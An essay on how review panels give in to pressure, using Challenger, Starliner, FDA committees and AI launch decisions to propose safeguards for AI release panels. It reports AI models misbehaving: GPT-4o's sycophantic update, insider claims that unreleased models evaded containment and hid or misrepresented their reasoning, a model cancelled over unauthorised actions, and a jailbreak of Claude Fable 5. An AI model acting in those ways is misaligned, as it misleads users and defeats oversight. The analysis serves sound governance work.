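A rule against reopening a no-go decision to meet a launch date works only if panel members are secure enough to enforce it. People who want a launch can hurry the panel, point to happy customers, choose its members or stop consulting it, and a government can pressure it from outside. The best-documented case of a review giving in to pressure is the one before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, because a presidential commission later questioned most of the people who took part.

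### The night before the Challenger launch

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping at the joints. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the events of 27 January 1986, the day before the launch (times are Eastern):

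1. At about 2:30 p.m., engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah discussed a forecast of extreme cold at the launch site, perhaps as low as 18°F overnight. They worried that cold, stiff rubber would seal the joints too slowly.
2. At 5:45, Thiokol told managers at Marshall that the launch should wait. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and did not warn him.
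3. At 8:45, in a larger teleconference, Thiokol's engineers presented their data. The worst leak past a seal had come a year earlier, on the coldest launch so far, when the seals were at 53°F. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, recommended waiting until they were at least that warm.
4. Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy said he was "appalled", though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, rejected the engineers' reasoning.
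5. At about 10:30, Thiokol asked for five minutes alone and took thirty. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching, without polling the engineers.
6. At about 11, Joe Kilminster, another of the four, read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it to NASA.

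Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay until managers told him it was not his concern. Neither Aldrich nor his superior nor the launch director knew about Thiokol's objection when Challenger lifted off the next morning. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people aboard died.

Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, normally had to convince NASA's Marshall center that they were ready. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineering head, Robert Lund, testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not. Nobody had announced the change, and Lund did not notice it until several days later. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, could not quantify his concern when asked, which would normally have been a reason to wait. A panel can guard against this reversal by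 printing on the ballot that the company has to show the model is safe to release.

NASA's managers did have some evidence for their position. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. Seals with pieces cut out of them had still held in tests, though at ordinary temperatures. In two other tests seals had worked at 30°F, though not in a real booster joint. Mulloy had a reasonable complaint about timing, since Thiokol was in effect proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. He accepted that he might have said the rule could delay the launch until April.

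The engineers could have made a stronger case from the data. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* cites the statistician Edward Tufte's view that a full record of the seals' performance would probably have changed the decision. Investigators later counted seal damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300 (35/10,626). This calculation benefits from hindsight, and the engineers had only about six hours to prepare. But much of the evidence was in the launches without damage, and a panel can always ask to see such cases as well as the failures.

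A rule about reversals would have helped even without better statistics. When specialists' advice changes from no-go to go within hours, the panel should ask the specialists themselves what new evidence changed their minds. Both versions of the advice should then go to the decision-maker. Mulloy did tell the director of Marshall at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern, but he presented it as settled. Reinartz's question to everyone on the call was a poor check, because Thiokol's engineers had just watched their own managers overrule them. If he had asked each engineer by name, they would at least have had to repeat their objection or withdraw it.

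### Broken rules or shifting standards

The commission blamed both the people and the reporting system. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of seal damage, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row without top managers knowing.

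The sociologist Diane Vaughan had a similar suspicion at first, telling Columbia Magazine that the Challenger disaster had looked like "a typical case of misconduct" (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* reports that after studying the records, she concluded that the supposed violations were consistent with NASA's rules and that the commission had made a mistake.

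Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, attributes the accident to what she calls the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a warning sign as normal. Engineers would find unexpected damage to a seal, officially acknowledge it, analyse it and conclude that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle would then fly and return safely. The next time they found damage, they would compare it with what they had accepted before instead of with the original design, which allowed for no seal damage.

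Small steps of this kind add up quickly. If a panel accepts each new model as long as it breaks its instructions no more than 20% more often than the last one, the tenth successor could break them about six times as often as the original model (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2), even though every approval followed the rules.

NASA needed better reporting and more protection for engineers if the main fault was that managers hid bad news, but if the standard itself had shifted, as Vaughan argues, better reporting might only have sent reassuring analyses to more people. Some of the commission's own evidence supports her. Aldrich testified that after early 1985 the readiness reviews merely noted further seal erosion and called it "not of concern", and that the booster project did not log it as an anomaly. But Vaughan's account of the preceding years doesn't excuse what happened the night before the launch, when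 engineers recognised the danger and nobody told the people in charge of the launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applied Vaughan's idea to both shuttle losses. The chapter is less independent support than it appears because Vaughan largely wrote it, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* points out. The Columbia loss is still a good example. Foam had come off one part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and each safe return made the next foam loss look more ordinary.

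A panel can resist this drift by comparing every model with its original limit as well as with the previous model. Exceptions should expire after one release. If executives ask for the same exception a third time, the panel should vote openly on whether to change the limit, because by then the exception has in practice replaced it.

### What Boeing's Starliner showed

NASA handled the two no-go votes before its 2006 shuttle flight openly, which suggested it had learned from both accidents. Its experience with Boeing's Starliner capsule, which took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024, is less encouraging. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that five thrusters failed on the way in, and that the capsule could not dock until the crew and controllers had recovered four. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing over whether the astronauts should come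 home in it.

That August, NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said he was focused on "combating organizational silence", even if it slowed the decision, The Space Review reported. NASA sent Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. During Starliner's descent another thruster failed, leaving one working thruster for that direction of control. If that had failed too, anyone on board would have died. The critics were right that the risk was serious, though the astronauts might well have survived the trip.

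The decision was cautious, but the discussions behind it were often bad. Investigators interviewed 66 people for a report that NASA published in February 2026. Interviewees described shouting in meetings and said that arguing against the programme's optimistic managers felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some thought NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Lund had described almost exactly this 40 years earlier. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that staff saw leaders as "dismissive of dissenting views".

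These are people's impressions, and the most quotable remarks may not be typical. But NASA accepted the findings and admitted that its goal of having two companies that could carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Boeing said it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and had changed its culture.

NASA's formal dissent procedure did not prevent any of this. Officials explained in August 2024 that nobody had filed a dissent because there was not yet a decision to dissent from. A right of appeal therefore comes too late to fix a lopsided discussion. Members need to record their risk estimates during the discussion, and the chair should check regularly that the burden of proof is still on the company.

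The schedule also did harm. Managers kept moving the launch date back a little at a time, so the programme spent 41 of the 60 months before the flight within six months of a planned launch, when requests for more testing are least welcome. If an AI company has to delay a model, it should allow enough time for the missing work and announce a new date only after the panel has seen the results.

### When users like a model that testers distrust

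AI companies face a different kind of pressure because they can find out within hours whether customers like a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how the company approved the update.

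OpenAI's update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test against the old version seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk at length with each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update.

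OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call" and said it should have paid more attention to its testers.

The user figures were weaker evidence than they looked. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests relied on similar ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not it is good for people. The testers were judging something other than approval, so their unease deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

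As a result, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block one. Until then, it had mostly used its deception and hallucination tests to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It planned to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models early.

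These rules are good because they let a well-founded doubt outweigh a product's popularity. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, over concerns about honesty and unauthorised actions, is consistent with them. But that model had done badly on measured tests, so it is still unclear whether the company would stop a launch because a few testers felt uneasy and could not say why.

A panel can take such testers seriously without giving them a veto. It could give them two or three days to find examples of what bothers them, with help from people who can turn those examples into a test. If they find nothing, the launch can go ahead. A few days would probably have been enough in April 2025, since the problem became obvious over one weekend of public use. However, far more people were using the model by then.

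### What employees said they feared in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. They also said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

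Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought their leaders didn't realize how severe the risks had become. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that harmed its own interests. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

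Anonymous sources are self-selected, and worried people are more likely to call a reporter. The article describes no case in which executives released a model over the objections of their safety staff, and OpenAI had cancelled a release only two months earlier. But many of these employees own shares in their companies, so their warnings go against their financial interest. It is also a bad sign if people with direct knowledge of a model think a journalist is more likely to act on their concerns than their own management.

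Companies could find out how common these fears are by surveying technical staff anonymously before each major release. An outside body should run the survey and send the results to the board and executives at the same time. The survey should ask how likely respondents think serious harm is and what they base that estimate on, since nearly everyone would answer yes to "Are you concerned?" The panel shouldn't treat the survey as a vote, because most respondents won't have seen all the evidence. But if the people who tested a model are much more worried than the people presenting it, the panel should postpone its decision until it knows why.

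### Who chooses the members, and who pays them

Panel members are under pressure before they meet if someone with a stake in the decision chose them. US law bars FDA committee members from taking part in matters that affect their finances, but the agency can grant a waiver if it decides that its need for their expertise outweighs the conflict of interest.

The evidence doesn't clearly support a total ban on financial ties, though a ban would be simpler. In 2014, health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter published a study of nearly 1,400 FDA committee members who voted at drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company behind the drug had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it compared with members who had no ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, this would raise the chance to 60%. Members who sat on advisory boards for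 that company alone had about five times the odds, which would raise the chance to 83%.

Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like those with no ties. Those with ties to both may be the specialists whom every company wants to consult, and a panel that excluded them could lose a lot of knowledge without becoming much less biased. But Kanter could not assign ties at random, so money may not have caused all of the difference in voting. Some members may have worked for a company because they already believed in its drugs.

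BioSpace describes a stricter approach at the FDA. In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, moved to remove drug company employees from its committees, though they could still attend meetings. Kristina Capiak, a consultant, called the aim understandable but thought the policy might have reduced the committees' access to specialised knowledge. Industry representatives generally had no vote, so the change probably affected what members heard more than how they voted.

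The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy covers people who could gain from a report's conclusions, but it does not treat a strong opinion as a conflict if the person has nothing to gain. The IPCC deals with strong opinions by choosing authors who disagree with one another. Separating interests from opinions would be especially useful for AI panels, because companies and their critics could otherwise disqualify any researcher who had publicly disagreed with them about whether the companies' models were safe.

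When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said that outside reviewers should know AI safety research well, have reason to be candid about the company and be free of major conflicts of interest. The second requirement is unusual and valuable, because a reviewer who owns no shares in the company may still want its next contract. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers and judges whether they meet these criteria. It also controls their access to its models, which an evaluator may need as much as money.

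Letting a company choose its reviewers can defeat every other safeguard. Suppose a model is unsafe, but each competent reviewer has a 30% chance of thinking it safe. A company that hears three opinions and appoints the most favourable reviewer has a 66% chance of getting a review that calls the model safe (1 − 0.7^3). This can happen even if everyone is honest and the appointed reviewer has no conflicts of interest.

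A company could prevent this by letting a board committee or an outside scientific body appoint members before anyone knows which models they will review. Members should serve fixed terms, perhaps three years without reappointment, so that they cannot earn a second term by being agreeable. Executives should not be able to dismiss them. Employees on the panel are harder to protect because their careers also depend on the company. At the least, someone who isn't responsible for the launch should decide their pay and promotion, and outsiders should hold enough seats to block a release under the panel's decision rule.

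### Not asking the panel

A decision-maker who can't control a panel may stop convening it. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who headed the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from committees that vote on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The FDA had held seven committee meetings since President Trump returned to office that January, down from 22 in the same period a year earlier.

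Tidmarsh said the meetings took a tremendous amount of work, and he would rather put that effort into questions that affect many products, such as what a trial of drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy should measure. He also called the meetings redundant, because the agency had begun to publish its letters explaining why it rejected a drug.

His first argument has some merit. A committee that decides what counts as good evidence before a particular company's drug comes up is under much less pressure than one that meets while investors are waiting. An AI panel should likewise set its tests and limits in advance. But it must still judge whether a given product meets the standard, which is often the hardest part.

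The second argument is much weaker. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, pointed out that the agency issues a rejection letter after it has decided, but asks a committee for advice while it can still change its mind. The letters also cover only rejections, so they couldn't have provided any warning about a drug the FDA was about to approve. Robert Califf, the former commissioner who had wanted fewer votes, found Tidmarsh's reasoning "hard to follow" and said that officials benefit from hearing other experts before they decide.

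Meanwhile the FDA turned to hand-picked "expert panels", such as the one on hormone treatments that never voted. Craven reports that Daval and Kesselheim also objected that the agency did not screen these experts for conflicts of interest in advance and seemed to have invited many of them because it already knew their views. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research group and attended the hormone panel, told KFF Health News that the public had no chance to review its materials or comment on them.

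The panels may also be unlawful. Federal law requires open meetings and published documents when an agency seeks advice from an outside group, but a 1993 court ruling applied this only to people who advise "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". The FDA states on its website that individual panelists may offer recommendations. Daval and Kesselheim think this wording may be an attempt to use that loophole. Kanter doubted that anyone would gain enough from a lawsuit to bring one. If the safeguards for AI panels apply only to a body that deliberates together, an organisation can avoid them by asking the same people for separate opinions.

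People in charge find it easier to value a panel when it constrains someone else. Makary had himself called it "a slap in the face to science" in 2022 when the FDA approved Covid boosters for teenagers without consulting its vaccine committee.

After July 2025, no committee discussed a drug application for nine months, though vaccine advisers met twice to choose strains for seasonal vaccines. Hostility to outside advice may be only part of the reason. BioSpace's sources also mentioned staff shortages, an emphasis on speed and unstable leadership, with the drug centre on its fifth head in 16 months. The share of new drugs that committees reviewed had also been shrinking for more than a decade. When meetings resumed on 30 April 2026, the consultant Rob Albarano called it a restart only "in a narrow sense", because the causes of the slowdown remained.

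In 2025 the FDA official Vinay Prasad cancelled a committee meeting on deramiocel, a Capricor therapy, and the agency then rejected the drug. Capricor published a reply, so each side argued its case in letters. A committee finally met in July 2026 and voted the drug down. The meeting was apparently chaotic and contentious (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026), but independent experts questioned both sides in public, which gave patients more reason to accept the answer than an exchange of letters could.

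AI companies can avoid their panels even more easily, because few laws require them to have one. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, can decide without the company's Safety Advisory Group. The rules should specify which models must go to the panel before release, such as any that do significantly better than their predecessors on dangerous tasks. Two or three members should also be able to call a meeting. If executives skip the panel in an emergency, they should give the board their reasons in writing and bring the decision to the panel within days. A count of skipped reviews would be worth publishing for the same reason as a count of overruled ones.

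### The order against Claude Fable 5

A company can also face political pressure after its own review has cleared a model for release. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order under US export controls to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

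Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Before the release, testers including the US and UK governments had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a method that defeated them broadly.

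*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, also describes how the order came about. Another company found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. A Wall Street Journal headline that Sexton cites points to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed to make the model safe.

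Sexton asks whether officials would have issued a similar order over a jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable, or whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after its relationship with the Department of War broke down. The question is reasonable because two similar models were treated differently. But Anthropic was not the administration's only target. In the same month, the administration also had OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 to customers the government had cleared. The two cases still differed greatly, since OpenAI agreed to limit a model before its wide release, while Anthropic had to withdraw one already in use.

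The public evidence does not establish the motive for the order. Most of the technical details come from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, and officials may have had classified reasons. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is an argument about marginal risk, so even if it is correct, it does not show that Fable 5 was safe. The case against the procedure is much stronger. The order came without a published standard or a written technical finding, so neither the company nor the public could tell whether the recall was justified or political. Anthropic said it supports a government power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

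Before officials restrict one model because of a flaw, they should run the same test on its closest competitors. For a jailbreak that consists of a few written instructions, this might take an afternoon. If the other models fail too, officials can restrict all of them or none. If only one fails, they can use the result to answer a charge of favouritism. Classified evidence could go to a few reviewers with security clearance who don't work for the company or report to the officials who ordered the restriction. The order should expire after a short period, such as 14 days, unless those reviewers find that the evidence supports it.

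Deciding where such reviewers should work is harder. Sexton considers two options. The first is the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models but has a budget of only $15 million and belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent the letter. The second is to license private auditors, but the AI companies would pay them, and they might approve models without real scrutiny. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model, so a political appointee would still make the decision. One way to reduce both problems would be to have companies pay into a common fund, have an official body assign auditors by lot, and require a published finding before any suspension lasts longer than a few days.

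A company's own panel cannot refuse a lawful order, but it can keep its technical judgement separate. The panel should record its view and reasons if the government stops a model the panel considers safe, or if officials press for the release of one it considers dangerous. Otherwise the company's records will not show which decisions were based on evidence about the model and which on government instructions.
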